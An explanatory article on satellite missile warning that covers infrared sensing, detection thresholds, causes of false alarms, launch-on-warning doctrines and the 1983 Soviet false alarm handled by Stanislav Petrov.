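# AI in satellite missile warning: false alarms, deception and nuclear crises

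## How does satellite missile warning work, and who acts on it?

The United States, Russia and China operate early-warning satellites that detect missile launches, mainly by the infrared radiation from a rocket's exhaust plume. Ground stations turn the satellites' measurements into reports, military commands judge whether the reports indicate an attack, and national leaders may then have only minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in response. This process is part of what the US military calls nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces.

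Warning systems make two kinds of errors. A false alarm is a report of a launch or an attack that isn't happening. A missed detection is a real launch that the system reports too late to be of use or doesn't report at all. Engineers balance the two by setting the detection threshold, the signal level above which the system reports an event. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

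Software has long done part of the sorting, and the US military wants machine learning, in which software learns rules from example data, to do more of it. In 2025 the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told Congress that artificial intelligence was central to modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but that humans would still make the final decision on nuclear use. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, infer from his testimony that the work has probably begun.

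Governments keep most warning procedures secret. One exception is STRATCOM's instruction SI 534-16, a 111-page rulebook for missile warning issued in September 2011. STRATCOM released a redacted version in November 2018 after a freedom-of-information request by the Nautilus Institute, a research group. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, by the institute's director, Hayes (2026), explains how the instruction's parts fit together. Hayes cautions that STRATCOM may have superseded the instruction and replaced many of its procedures and computers, though he thinks the basic design still holds. The details of sites and procedures taken from the instruction below date from 2011.

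### From the plume to the command centre

Suppose an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) leaves a silo in Russia, aimed at the United States. Its engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, during which the hot exhaust is one of the brightest infrared sources on that part of the Earth. Once the engines stop, the missile coasts through space and is much fainter. Satellites built to detect the exhaust therefore get their best data at the start of the flight, and the ground station has to project the rest of the path from that data.

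Most American early-warning satellites sit in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where they circle at the rate the Earth turns and so stay over one region. The far north is at the edge of their view, so other sensors cover it from highly elliptical orbits, which keep them over the Arctic for hours at a time. The oldest American warning satellites, those of the Defense Support Program (DSP), scanned the surface about six times a minute, according to Fakti.bg's *Satellites that monitored the threat of World War III*, so a launch produced a series of detections about ten seconds apart. When two satellites detect the same plume from different angles, which STRATCOM calls stereo coverage, the ground station can locate it in three dimensions.

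The data go to a Mission Control Station at Buckley, in Colorado, where software and operators combine them into an event report. Two fixed sites could process and release data at the same time, one as the primary and the other as backup. The system sent each message over two links at once, a fast one for peacetime and a slower one better able to survive an attack, and the receiving computers discarded the duplicate.

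STRATCOM divides missile warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out an event, such as a launch or a nuclear explosion, from known satellites and from noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means using features such as the launch site and direction of flight to work out whether the event threatens US interests. Notification means passing the result to command centres by computer link or voice, with the who, what, when and where needed for a decision.

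On these definitions, discrimination separates dangerous launches from harmless ones. It presupposes a launch, so most noise has to be rejected during detection. STRATCOM acknowledges that each of the three roles has its own rate of anomalous reports, which operators can adjust, but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Yet it also repeatedly requires strategic warning to be "unambiguous". Hayes thinks it misleading, if not delusional, to design a system on the assumption that its information will be unambiguous, and STRATCOM's statement about anomalous reports is good evidence for his view.

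Launches are also common. Hayes says operators at Buckley typically see between six and 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, and hundreds in a day during wars such as those in Ukraine and Iran. They spend most of their time on real launches that do not threaten North America. The Russian ICBM enters the system as another launch, distinguished by its destination.

### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

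Dual phenomenology means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects, usually infrared and radar. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust plume, while radars detect radio waves that bounce off the missile or its warheads. A single natural cause is unlikely to mislead both. For example, sunlight on a cloud may look like a plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track.

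SI 534-16 lists American radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, and a further one, PARCS, that characterises attacks. All of them face the routes that missiles would take towards North America. They cannot detect a missile below their horizon, so they would detect an ICBM from Russia perhaps ten minutes after launch, well after the satellites' warning.

Accounts differ on what happens during the wait. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Under SI 534-16, however, a sensor's operators can notify command centres of anything that has the characteristics of a launch. The two accounts are compatible if "alert" means the judgement that an attack is probably under way, and "notification" means the first report from the satellites. This also fits the timing,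 since officers could hardly wait for radar data before they started talking. On that reading, a false infrared report can start the warning process by itself, and the second sensor serves to stop it.

STRATCOM assesses dual phenomenology, the confirmation of a launch by both infrared and radar sensors, by measuring the coverage of each type separately. It rates a system green when it covers at least 75 percent of a threat area, yellow between 25 and 75 percent, and red below that. So a green rating can leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered. A second sensor may not be able to confirm a missile from an unexpected direction, especially one launched from a submarine.

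A third set of sensors, also in orbit, can determine whether a nuclear weapon has exploded, but cannot help a leader who has to decide before one does.

### Who decides that it is an attack

The report now reaches the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly. A subordinate centre correlates data from all sources and makes a recommendation. NORAD's commander validates the event and tells both governments whether North America is under attack. STRATCOM supplies the missile warning on which NORAD relies, and it takes over the assessment if the responsible command cannot make one. The same information goes to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which connects the commands with the president and the secretary of defense.

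The officers confer by telephone in up to three stages. First, in a missile display conference, duty officers at the warning and command centres compare what their sensors show. If the event still looks like a possible threat, they convene a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior commanders. The last stage is the missile attack conference, which brings in the president. These are the Cold War names. SI 534-16 refers to National Event and National Threat conferences, so the military may have renamed or rearranged the stages since.

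Most events stop at the lowest level of review. Hayes reproduces figures from a 1985 thesis by Barbara Marsh at the Naval Postgraduate School, showing that routine missile display conferences more than doubled in the early 1980s relative to the late 1970s, and conferences to evaluate possible threats rose fourfold. But only six events went as far as a threat assessment conference, so the review process evidently filtered out many events at that time. No equivalent data for recent years are public, so nobody outside the government can check how well it does so now, with far more missiles, satellites and aircraft to track.

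If the commanders judge the attack to be real, the decision passes to the president, who alone has the authority to order the use of American nuclear weapons. Software at the command centres calculates each incoming weapon's trajectory, predicted point of impact and time to target, and presents options. Saltini and colleagues stress that these systems do not make launch decisions. Once the president has chosen, other software helps compose an authenticated order to the crews.

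All of these steps have to happen during the missile's flight. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) fired from near the coast can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, and one fired from a distant patrol area takes longer. Satellites detect an ICBM's plume within the first minute or so. Processing, the first call and an initial assessment last until about the fifth minute, and radar confirmation comes at around the tenth or later. A launch order then needs several minutes to reach the crews, and their missiles need time to get clear of the silos before the warheads land. A president who waits for radar confirmation therefore has about ten minutes, possibly fewer, to be briefed and decide. If an SLBM is fired at Washington from close range, there may be no time for a considered decision at all. These figures are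 rounded and vary with distance and trajectory.

### A faster system for shorter missiles

The chain described so far is the strategic warning system, which warns national leaders of missile attack on the homeland. Its formal name in the United States is Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment. (The word "tactical" is confusing here. In military usage, tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, whereas strategic warning often means intelligence, days or weeks ahead, that one is coming. Hayes and his reviewers found that SI 534-16 runs the two together.)

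A theatre warning system runs alongside the strategic one and warns forces and allies in a region of shorter-range missiles. The American one is the Theater Event System. A short-range missile may land within a few minutes, and troops who are told in time can take shelter. Regional commanders have therefore adopted what they call "assured" warning, which means they want reports as quickly as possible and accept that more of them will be false. This is justified because a needless run to the shelter wastes only a few minutes. The strategic system puts accuracy first because a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions.

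The first unit to detect a regional launch opens a conference call and reads out a set formula with the country of origin and, where commanders want it, the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center then determines whether the event is real and what it is. If the report was false, the unit sends a cancellation and announces it on the same call. In peacetime, an operator has to take two actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice, which guards against accidental reports. In a crisis or in wartime, the site commander may reduce this to one action, which weakens the safeguard when people are most ready to believe a false report.

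The two systems are formally separate, but they use the same infrared satellites and the same control station. STRATCOM's list of possible errors includes mistyping, in which an operator reports a regional missile as a different class of event, or the reverse. Hayes concludes that a regional error could now spread within seconds or minutes into a centralised global system, whereas the looser networks of the Cold War might have damped it. The shared equipment makes this plausible, but he cites no case of it happening and relies on a document from 2011, so the risk is inferred from the system's design rather than measured.

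### The satellites in late 2026

The American constellation is changing. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two DSP satellites, ending a series that the US military began launching in 1970, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026). Missile warning now relies mainly on the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). *Space System Command Celebrates Five Year Anniversary*, an official article from August 2026 (Sodders), lists six SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit and several sensors in highly elliptical orbits. Fakti.bg gives the number of those sensors as four.

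The designated successor, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), has yet to reach orbit. Its first geosynchronous satellite has been ready to launch since January 2026, and the Space Force planned to launch it in May. In February, however, a solid motor on a Vulcan rocket malfunctioned and the service paused its Vulcan missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By October the launch was due in the "coming months". The programme was also meant to include two more geosynchronous satellites and two polar ones to cover the Arctic. ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities* reports that the Space Force requested no money for the polar pair in fiscal 2027, saying that satellites in lower orbits would cover the region. The House Armed Services Committee still voted to authorise $415 million for them.

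The lower satellites belong to a network that the Space Development Agency (SDA), part of the Space Force, is building about 1,000 kilometres up. Its Tracking Layer consists of small satellites with infrared sensors, and its Transport Layer of small satellites that relay the data. A satellite at that height can detect fainter objects than one in geosynchronous orbit, but it covers a small area and soon moves on, so the network has to combine data from several satellites to follow one missile. Smith (2026), in *SDA's Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites*, reports that the first operational batch will have 28 tracking and 126 transport satellites, with service to begin in 2027. Launches so far have carried mostly transport satellites, including 21 in July and another 21 on 10 October (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*). Unlike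 SBIRS, the network will be continually renewed. SDA plans to order a new batch every two years, and each will need replacing about five years after launch, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Any software that processes the data will therefore have to be adapted as the sensors change.

Russia has fewer early-warning satellites. Its last Soviet-designed ones stopped working around 2014, and it relied on ground radars alone until it launched the first of a new type, Tundra, in November 2015. It launched five more by the end of 2022, all into highly elliptical orbits. At least one has since failed, and it is uncertain how many of the others still work. China began later and has put infrared satellites into orbit. It also has several large phased-array radars on the ground, which steer their beams electronically.

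| State | Early-warning satellites, October 2026 | What is replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | SBIRS: six in geosynchronous orbit, plus sensors in highly elliptical orbits (four by one count) | Next-Gen OPIR, first launch pending; SDA Tracking Layer, service due from 2027 |
| Russia | Tundra: six launched from 2015 to 2022, number still working uncertain | Tundra itself replaced the Soviet-era satellites |
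| China | Infrared satellites in orbit, number working uncertain | System still under development |

### Launch on warning

A warning matters most to a government that might launch nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before the warheads land. This is called launch on warning, or "launch under attack" in US documents. The option exists because missile silos don't move and an enemy knows where they are, so missiles left in them may be destroyed. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, so a state that trusts its submarines can wait to see whether a warning is true. Critics have proposed for decades that governments give up launch on warning.

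According to its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States can launch its nuclear forces during an attack but does not depend on doing so to be able to retaliate. The Russian nuclear doctrine that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 is more explicit, and includes "reliable" data on the launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies among the conditions for nuclear use. Neither text commits a leader to launch, and under both, somebody has to judge the data within minutes. Britain and France, which have no early-warning satellites in service, depend on submarines for retaliation.

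China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for most of that time it kept a small force that would have retaliated only after an attack had hit. The Pentagon now believes that this posture is changing. Its December 2025 report on Chinese military power assessed that China uses its radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming ICBMs and enable a counterstrike before the first warhead detonates, which the Pentagon calls early-warning counterstrike. Such a launch would be consistent with the pledge unless the warning were false, in which case China would unknowingly have used nuclear weapons first.

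China's procedure for checking a warning is much less clear. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that China probably does not require dual phenomenology, although it now has both kinds of sensor. They rely on Chinese military writing, which emphasizes fast reaction and contains little about false alarms, and on technical papers by military researchers who want to combine data from many sensors into a single judgment. They also cite an official at a Rocket Force academy who won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

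This is suggestive, but research papers show what interests engineers, which may differ from what a duty officer must do before calling the leadership. Richter and Tom, both students at Berkeley, acknowledge that nobody can judge the matter with high confidence from open sources. Some of their evidence also points in the opposite direction. In 2021, an author in the official *PLA Daily* cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a rule leaves the final decision to a person but doesn't specify how many independent sensors must agree before that person is called.

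## Why do infrared satellites report launches that did not happen?

An early-warning satellite measures the infrared brightness of many small patches of the Earth. Computers report a launch when a patch becomes bright enough and the bright point then moves like a rocket. A false alarm begins when something other than a launch meets these conditions, or when a sensor fault or noise produces the same signal.

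### What the sensor measures

Rocket exhaust usually contains hot water vapour and carbon dioxide. Both gases radiate strongly at about 2.7 micrometres (millionths of a metre), in the short-wave infrared, and carbon dioxide also radiates strongly at about 4.3 micrometres, in the mid-wave infrared. Satellite designers chose these bands because the same gases in the atmosphere absorb radiation at these wavelengths. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that sunlight reflected off the ground or a low cloud passes through the absorbing air twice, on the way down and on the way up, so little of it reaches the satellite. A plume above most of the air stands out against this dark background.

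With this choice, the air also hides the missile until it reaches an altitude of 10 to 15 kilometres, which takes a slow ICBM about a minute. The air does little to hide things already high up, such as the tops of tall clouds.

The DSP system used filtering and repeated scans to separate missiles from the remaining natural signals. During each ten-second spin, a DSP satellite swept a line of about 6,000 detectors across the Earth, and each detector recorded patches about one kilometre across. A digital filter removed the slowly varying parts of the signal. The satellite then sent the ground every remaining signal above a preset threshold, and software compared each bright patch with the same patch ten seconds earlier and later. A real missile usually moved to another patch between scans, whereas most natural signals hardly moved.

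This method threw away most of the raw measurements. Forden and colleagues infer from drawings and known data rates that Russian satellites of the time did nearly all their processing on the ground, which let engineers build a detailed record of how the background normally behaves. The newer American SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit transmit both the events they detect and the raw data, according to the U.S. Space Force's 2018 fact sheet *Space Based Infrared System*.

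DSP carried a scanning sensor, which covers a wide area but measures each patch only for an instant in each sweep. A staring sensor keeps a two-dimensional array of detectors pointed at one area and can measure it much more often. It is better at separating a plume from its surroundings, but it must be pointed very steadily, because a small wobble makes every cloud edge appear to flicker. Each geosynchronous SBIRS satellite has a scanner for global strategic warning and a "step-starer", which points at selected regions in turn, mainly for theatre warning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the scanner revisits each area twice as often as DSP did and is three times as sensitive. This makes it more sensitive to clouds and fires as well as to missiles.

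A satellite's orbit also affects what its sensor sees. A source directly below a satellite at 1,000 kilometres appears about 1,300 times as bright as it would from 36,000 kilometres, because brightness falls with the square of distance. A low satellite can also look sideways, so that a missile coasting in mid-flight appears against cold space, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Electro-optical sensors key to missile defense* points out. When the satellite looks down, however, the ground passes quickly beneath it, and a stationary fire moves across the image. Software has to subtract the satellite's motion to work out what is really moving. Highly elliptical orbits pose a similar problem. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of imaging characteristics of background in elliptical orbit infrared surveillance platform*, modelled how the orbit and the satellite's orientation change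 the image of the background, and concluded that such images place new demands on data processing.

### What else looks like a launch

*A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning Satellite* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most systematic public list of the causes of false alarms. It divides them into sources in the environment and faults or noise in the system. Most of the team worked at the Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy in Wuhan.

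Sunlight on high cloud is the most troublesome natural source of false alarms. The ice crystals in thin cirrus scatter light strongly, and the cloud sits above most of the absorbing air. If the Sun, the cloud and the satellite line up, the cloud can direct intense light into the sensor, as happened to a Soviet satellite in 1983. Snow, desert and calm sea also produce glints, but that light passes through more air, which absorbs more of it. Lawrie and Lomheim (2001), in *Advanced Electro-optical Space-Based Systems for Missile Surveillance*, found that sunlit cloud accounts for most of the structure still visible in the short-wave absorption band. They worked at the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US military on satellites. Conditions are worst near the edge of the Earth's disk, where the satellite is farthest from the missile and looks through the most air, and where clouds can scatter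 sunlight forward into the sensor. For launch sites in the northern hemisphere, Sun angles are most difficult around the summer solstice.

Fires can appear brighter than rockets to an infrared satellite. Li, Yan and colleagues calculated how bright 11,480 fires, recorded by a NASA instrument in August 2018, would have appeared to a warning satellite over the Americas (*Radiation Interference Characteristics of Sub-pixel Fire Points on Infrared Early Warning Satellite*, 2021). They compared the fires with the plume of a Titan IIIB, a large American space rocket, at an altitude of 18 kilometres. In the short-wave band, 45 fires were brighter than the plume, and the brightest was roughly ten times as bright. In the mid-wave band, 723 were brighter, and the brightest was roughly thirty times as bright.

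In the same calculation, the Titan's plume was about three times as bright in the short-wave band as in the mid-wave band, while most fires were brighter in the mid-wave band. A sensor that measures both bands can so separate most fires from plumes. The hottest fires are an exception, because hotter objects radiate more at shorter wavelengths. All the fire figures are estimates, because the team had to work out the fires' temperature and area from the NASA instrument's measurements at other wavelengths.

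Aircraft are harder to reject by movement because, like missiles, they move. Hayes notes that warning sensors pick up the afterburners of jet aircraft, which inject fuel into the exhaust for extra thrust. The 2020 review by Li and colleagues also reports that on 2 December 1990, hours before Iraq launched Scud missiles, a DSP satellite mistook a B-52 bomber in flight for a missile. The account is second-hand, taken from a 2006 Chinese conference paper, and is surprising because the B-52 has no afterburners.

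The Moon and other satellites reflect sunlight, and their motion relative to the warning satellite can resemble a missile's. Li, Song and colleagues (2019) analysed these sources in a separate paper, *Radiation characteristics analysis of space false alarm sources for infrared early warning*. Software can predict where the Moon and catalogued satellites will be, but the aurora is harder to predict because it shifts and flickers. It also occurs in the far north, across the routes that missiles would take between Russia and the United States.

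Some false signals come from inside the satellite. Heat and electronics add random noise to every reading. Detectors also respond slightly differently to the same light, so engineers calibrate them against the Moon, cold space or a heat source of known temperature. A detector that drifts out of calibration may read too bright every time. Energetic particles in space can release charge in a detector and produce a flash, usually in a single reading.

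Missiles are a small minority of what the satellites detect. The 2020 review counts more than 8,000 infrared events in the SBIRS data for 2014, of which 403 were missiles. The U.S. Space Force's *SMC's Remote Sensing Systems Acquisition Successes* lists just over 304 missile events that year. *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a page by the Washington think tank CSIS, also puts the total at 8,000, so missiles made up about four or five percent. The rest should not be counted as false alarms, because the Air Force also used the satellites to find things other than missiles. None of these sources reports how many events operators mistook for a launch.

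### Setting the threshold

In detection theory, the detection probability is the chance that a system reports a launch when one has taken place. The false-alarm probability is the chance that it reports one when there is only background and noise. Lowering the detection threshold raises both, so engineers have to choose between catching more launches and having fewer false alarms. Plotting one probability against the other for every threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve. To get a better curve, engineers need a better sensor, better processing or more data.

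The threshold has to be strict because a sensor takes so many readings. Suppose it has one million pixels and reads each of them once a second. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, it compares 86.4 billion readings with the threshold. For the sensor to average only one false exceedance a day (a reading above the threshold with no missile present), the probability of one in any single reading must be about 1.2 in 100 billion. If the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, the threshold has to be about 6.7 standard deviations above the mean noise level.

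Now suppose that a faint plume raises a pixel by five standard deviations on average. The table shows what different thresholds would do.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | False exceedances per day | Chance of detecting the plume in one reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 20 million | 93% |
| 5.0 | 25,000 | 50% |
| 6.0 | 85 | 16% |
| 6.7 | about 1 | 4% |

No row in the table is acceptable, but the system can solve this by requiring several consecutive readings to exceed the threshold. If the noise in each reading is independent, the probability of three consecutive false exceedances is the cube of the probability of one. Each reading can then have a false-exceedance probability of about 2.3 in 10,000, which corresponds to a threshold of about 3.5 standard deviations. The faint plume now has an 81 percent chance of passing all three readings, whereas at a threshold of 6.7 it had only a 13 percent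 chance of passing even one of the three. Waiting for the third reading adds two seconds.

Real designs use rules of this kind. Lawrie and Lomheim assumed that a satellite would report a missile after three detections in four scans, so a 95 percent chance of detecting it in each scan gave about a 99 percent chance of reporting it. Software can also use a method called track-before-detect, which adds up faint signals along many possible paths before applying a threshold. According to Li and colleagues, this method finds dimmer targets with fewer false alarms than testing each image separately, but it needs so much computing and memory that it is difficult to run in real time.

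### Why sunlight defeats the calculation

The benefit of three readings depends on how independent they are. Random detector noise changes from one reading to the next, but a glint that exceeds the threshold now will probably still exceed it a second later.

Suppose a million-pixel sensor takes one reading per second, and one pixel in 10,000 exceeds the threshold at each reading. That is 100 pixels every time. If the exceedances were independent, some pixel would exceed the threshold three times in a row about once every 12 days. But if they come from sunlit clouds that stay bright for several seconds, roughly 100 pixels will have exceeded it three times in a row at any given moment.

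The figure of one in 10,000 is realistic for a difficult scene. It comes from a simulation by Lawrie and Lomheim of a scanner viewing clouds at altitudes of 4 to 10 kilometres, with each detector covering a patch 1.8 kilometres across. When they doubled the width of the patch and kept the same threshold, the fraction rose to one in ten. Smaller patches need more detectors and a larger telescope, which make the satellite heavier and more expensive. The scenes were synthetic, and Lawrie and Lomheim thought the cloud brightness could be wrong by up to a factor of three.

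Cloud brightness isn't Gaussian either. Most of the scene may be dull, with a few very bright points at cloud edges, so you can't reliably estimate how often extreme values occur from the standard deviation alone. A Gaussian calculation might predict one reading above 6.7 standard deviations in a day when the scene produces many within a minute. Raising the threshold above the brightest glint would remove these false signals, but the system would also miss fainter missiles.

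Other tests help, but each has limits. Checking for movement rejects many clouds, because most move slowly, but a glint can shift as the angles between the Sun, the cloud and the satellite change. A second satellite viewing from another direction is unlikely to detect the same glint, but it would detect the same fire, because fires radiate in all directions. Comparing the two infrared bands identifies most fires but is less useful against glint, because sunlight, like the Titan's plume, is stronger at 2.7 micrometres than at 4.3.

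### Speed against certainty in American policy

The amount of evidence to require before reporting a launch depends on the time available and the harm that a false alarm or a missed launch would cause. Each extra reading requires another scan. With a ten-second scan, three readings take at least 20 seconds, which is a significant part of the warning time for a missile that lands within a few minutes.

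The "assured" warning policy for theatre missiles follows this reasoning. STRATCOM's instruction SI 534-16 requires a theatre report to include the estimated time of impact and either the impact point or the area at risk, and operators refine the report as more data arrive. While the Missile Warning Center checks the event, users receive a worst-case picture. On the curve, commanders choose a point with a high detection probability and many false alarms, and correct the mistakes afterwards.

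The instruction requires strategic warning to be unambiguous, and an ICBM's longer flight leaves time to gather more evidence from further scans, a second satellite and eventually radar. Missing a single plume may also matter less if the purpose is to detect a large attack, which would produce hundreds. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that Russia's system at the time could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches.

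The control station at Buckley releases theatre and strategic data over separate communications networks, but both come from the same satellites. Much of the difference between them must therefore lie in what software and operators require before they release a report. Requiring more evidence can make a strategic report much more reliable, but every useful threshold leaves some chance of a false alarm.

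### Dimmer, faster-burning and manoeuvring missiles

Newer missiles make the compromise worse. In the example above, a threshold of 3.5 standard deviations gave a 93 percent chance of detecting the faint plume in one reading, and noise pushed about 230 of the million pixels over the threshold each second. If the plume were half as bright, the threshold would have to drop to one standard deviation to keep the same chance of detection, and noise would push about 160,000 pixels over it each second.

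Some fires may also be bright enough to exceed a threshold set for missiles. The Titan's plume had an intensity of about 575 kilowatts per steradian (power radiated in a given direction) in the short-wave band. For theatre missiles, Lawrie and Lomheim discuss a threshold of 6 kilowatts per steradian. The median fire in the 2021 study by Li and colleagues measured 7, so more than half of the fires would have exceeded that threshold. The two studies may not have used exactly the same band, and later tests should reject most fires, but the system would first have to process them all.

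The shorter a missile's burn, the fewer readings a satellite gets. A sensor that scans every ten seconds gets between 12 and 24 readings of an ICBM that burns for three to five minutes and is visible after the first minute. It gets only about three of a missile that burns for one minute and rises above the air that absorbs its infrared light after 30 seconds. If the system requires three readings in a row, that leaves no margin for a missed one. Scanning every two seconds would give about 15 readings.

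Next-Gen OPIR, the planned successor to SBIRS, is supposed to address both problems. Lockheed Martin, which builds the satellites, says the sensors are designed for missiles with faster burns and dimmer signatures, according to Airforce Technology's *Raytheon delivers second missile-warning sensor for NGG satellite*. Raytheon, which makes the sensors, promises better sensitivity and tracking in a statement by its parent company, RTX (2026). Nobody can check these manufacturers' claims in orbit until the first satellite has flown.

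Manoeuvring weapons are harder to track after their engines stop. A ballistic missile then follows a path that computers can calculate from its position and speed. A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from its rocket and can turn as it flies through the upper atmosphere, so satellites have to keep following the vehicle itself, which is much dimmer than the rocket's plume. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an American air-power think tank, argues for satellites in several kinds of orbit partly to track such weapons. Tracking software also has to allow for turns, and the wider the range of movements it accepts, the more easily it can combine unrelated glints and noise into a false track.

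Cruise missiles and bombers are even harder for infrared satellites to detect. Richter and Tom note that these have weak infrared signatures compared with the plume of a ballistic missile, which makes it difficult to confirm such an attack with both infrared and radar.

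## What happened when sensors saw something real and misread it?

A sensor can work properly and still set off a false alarm if software or people mistake one real thing for another. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported American missile launches, probably because of reflected sunlight. In 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash that may have been a nuclear test. In 1995, a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile. People still disagree about all three events.

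### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

The Soviet satellite system, Oko ("eye"), was new in 1983. The military had accepted it for service the previous December, although it wasn't fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Forden and colleagues count nine satellites in highly elliptical orbits, while Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, counts seven in working order. The satellites monitored the American missile fields in turn. Soviet ground radars could give leaders up to 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30.

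On the night of 25–26 September, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was watching the American missile fields from near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. It viewed them across the Arctic, at the edge of the Earth's disk. The designers had chosen this grazing angle to darken the background, because sunlight from it would have to pass through more of the absorbing air. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field, would have continued to the Sun at the moment of the alarm. So close to the autumn equinox, high cloud over Montana could have acted as a mirror and made the background much brighter instead.

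The satellite's data went to Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. His regular job was improving the system's software. Shortly after midnight the computer reported a missile launch, then four more over the next few minutes, and the warning rose to "missile attack". Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the computer had rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A rating like this reflects only the software's tests, so a reflection that passes all of them does not lower it.

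The crew checked the equipment and programs and found no fault, but the operators watching the satellite's picture directly couldn't see a launch. Petrov called the next command centre up the chain and reported that the alarm was false.

Stanislav Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the 1983 alarm false. He thought the United States would start a war with a massive attack, so five missiles made no sense. He also thought an attack without a preceding crisis was unlikely, even at a tense time, and he knew the new system had produced false alarms before. In an interview quoted by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, he also cited "a funny feeling in my gut". The argument from numbers was sound, but it depended on luck. According to Forden and colleagues, the missile count rose as one cloud after another began to reflect the Sun, so more cloud could have produced a more believable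 attack.

Ground radar couldn't have helped Petrov when he made his decision, although later retellings often add that the radars failed to confirm the missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, for example, mentions the empty radar screens alongside his doubts about the satellites. Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had decided in under five minutes, but missiles from Montana would have needed about 15 minutes to climb into the radars' view. The lack of radar detections became evidence of a false alarm only after that.

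### Three officers, three accounts

Almost no documents about the alarm are public. Podvig notes that most of what is known about Soviet nuclear accidents comes from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence forces, described the alarm in a military history journal in 1993, ten years after it happened. Petrov gave his best-known interviews after that.

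A commemorative volume, Поздеев (2019), *Зона ответственности* (Pozdeyev, *Zone of Responsibility*), reprints Votintsev's account with the recollections of two other generals, and the three men disagree about basic facts. The other two are Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded Petrov's unit, and Yevgeny Gavrilin, then a colonel, who represented the directorate that had ordered the system and took part in the inquiry.

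| Officer | Date of the alarm | How far it went | Head of the inquiry | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votintsev | July 1983 | Petrov stopped it before it reached the warning system's main command post | Varennikov, first deputy chief of the General Staff | Unfinished software, in conditions of "heightened solar activity" |
| Sobinov | Night of 25–26 September 1983 | It reached the main command post, and Petrov then reported it as false | Not named | Not stated |
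| Gavrilin | Not given | It stayed inside the warning system | Shabanov, a deputy defence minister | The satellite's view was crossing the line between day and night |

Sobinov's date matches Petrov's, and July is probably a slip of memory. The date matters less than how far the alarm went. Podvig thinks the computers automatically passed it up to the General Staff, where such alarms arrived fairly regularly, and that Petrov's assessment followed. Petrov also recalled the General Staff calling him for more information, and Votintsev himself writes that the warning system automatically sends its reports to displays at the national command posts. It is therefore more likely that Petrov corrected an alarm his superiors had already received than that he kept it from them.

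All the explanations of the cause involve the Sun, but they differ. Votintsev's phrase "heightened solar activity" would normally mean flares and energetic particles, though he may have meant strong sunlight, and Podvig, who cites him, writes of "difficult lighting conditions". Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a guess, and they didn't establish that there was any high cloud over Montana that day. Later retellings, including RFE/RL's, present the guess as something investigators discovered. The explanation is plausible and fits the geometry, but nobody has published the data that would confirm it.

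Gavrilin's memoir suggests why the inquiry also had trouble. The fault had occurred on a satellite, so the investigators had only its telemetry. They argued for three days and nights near Serpukhov. The warning forces blamed the designers, and the designers' representatives tried to blame the crew. Petrov later said investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat, and Gavrilin's account makes this believable, at least of the designers. Votintsev and Sobinov praised Petrov's conduct. According to RFE/RL, his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him over paperwork.

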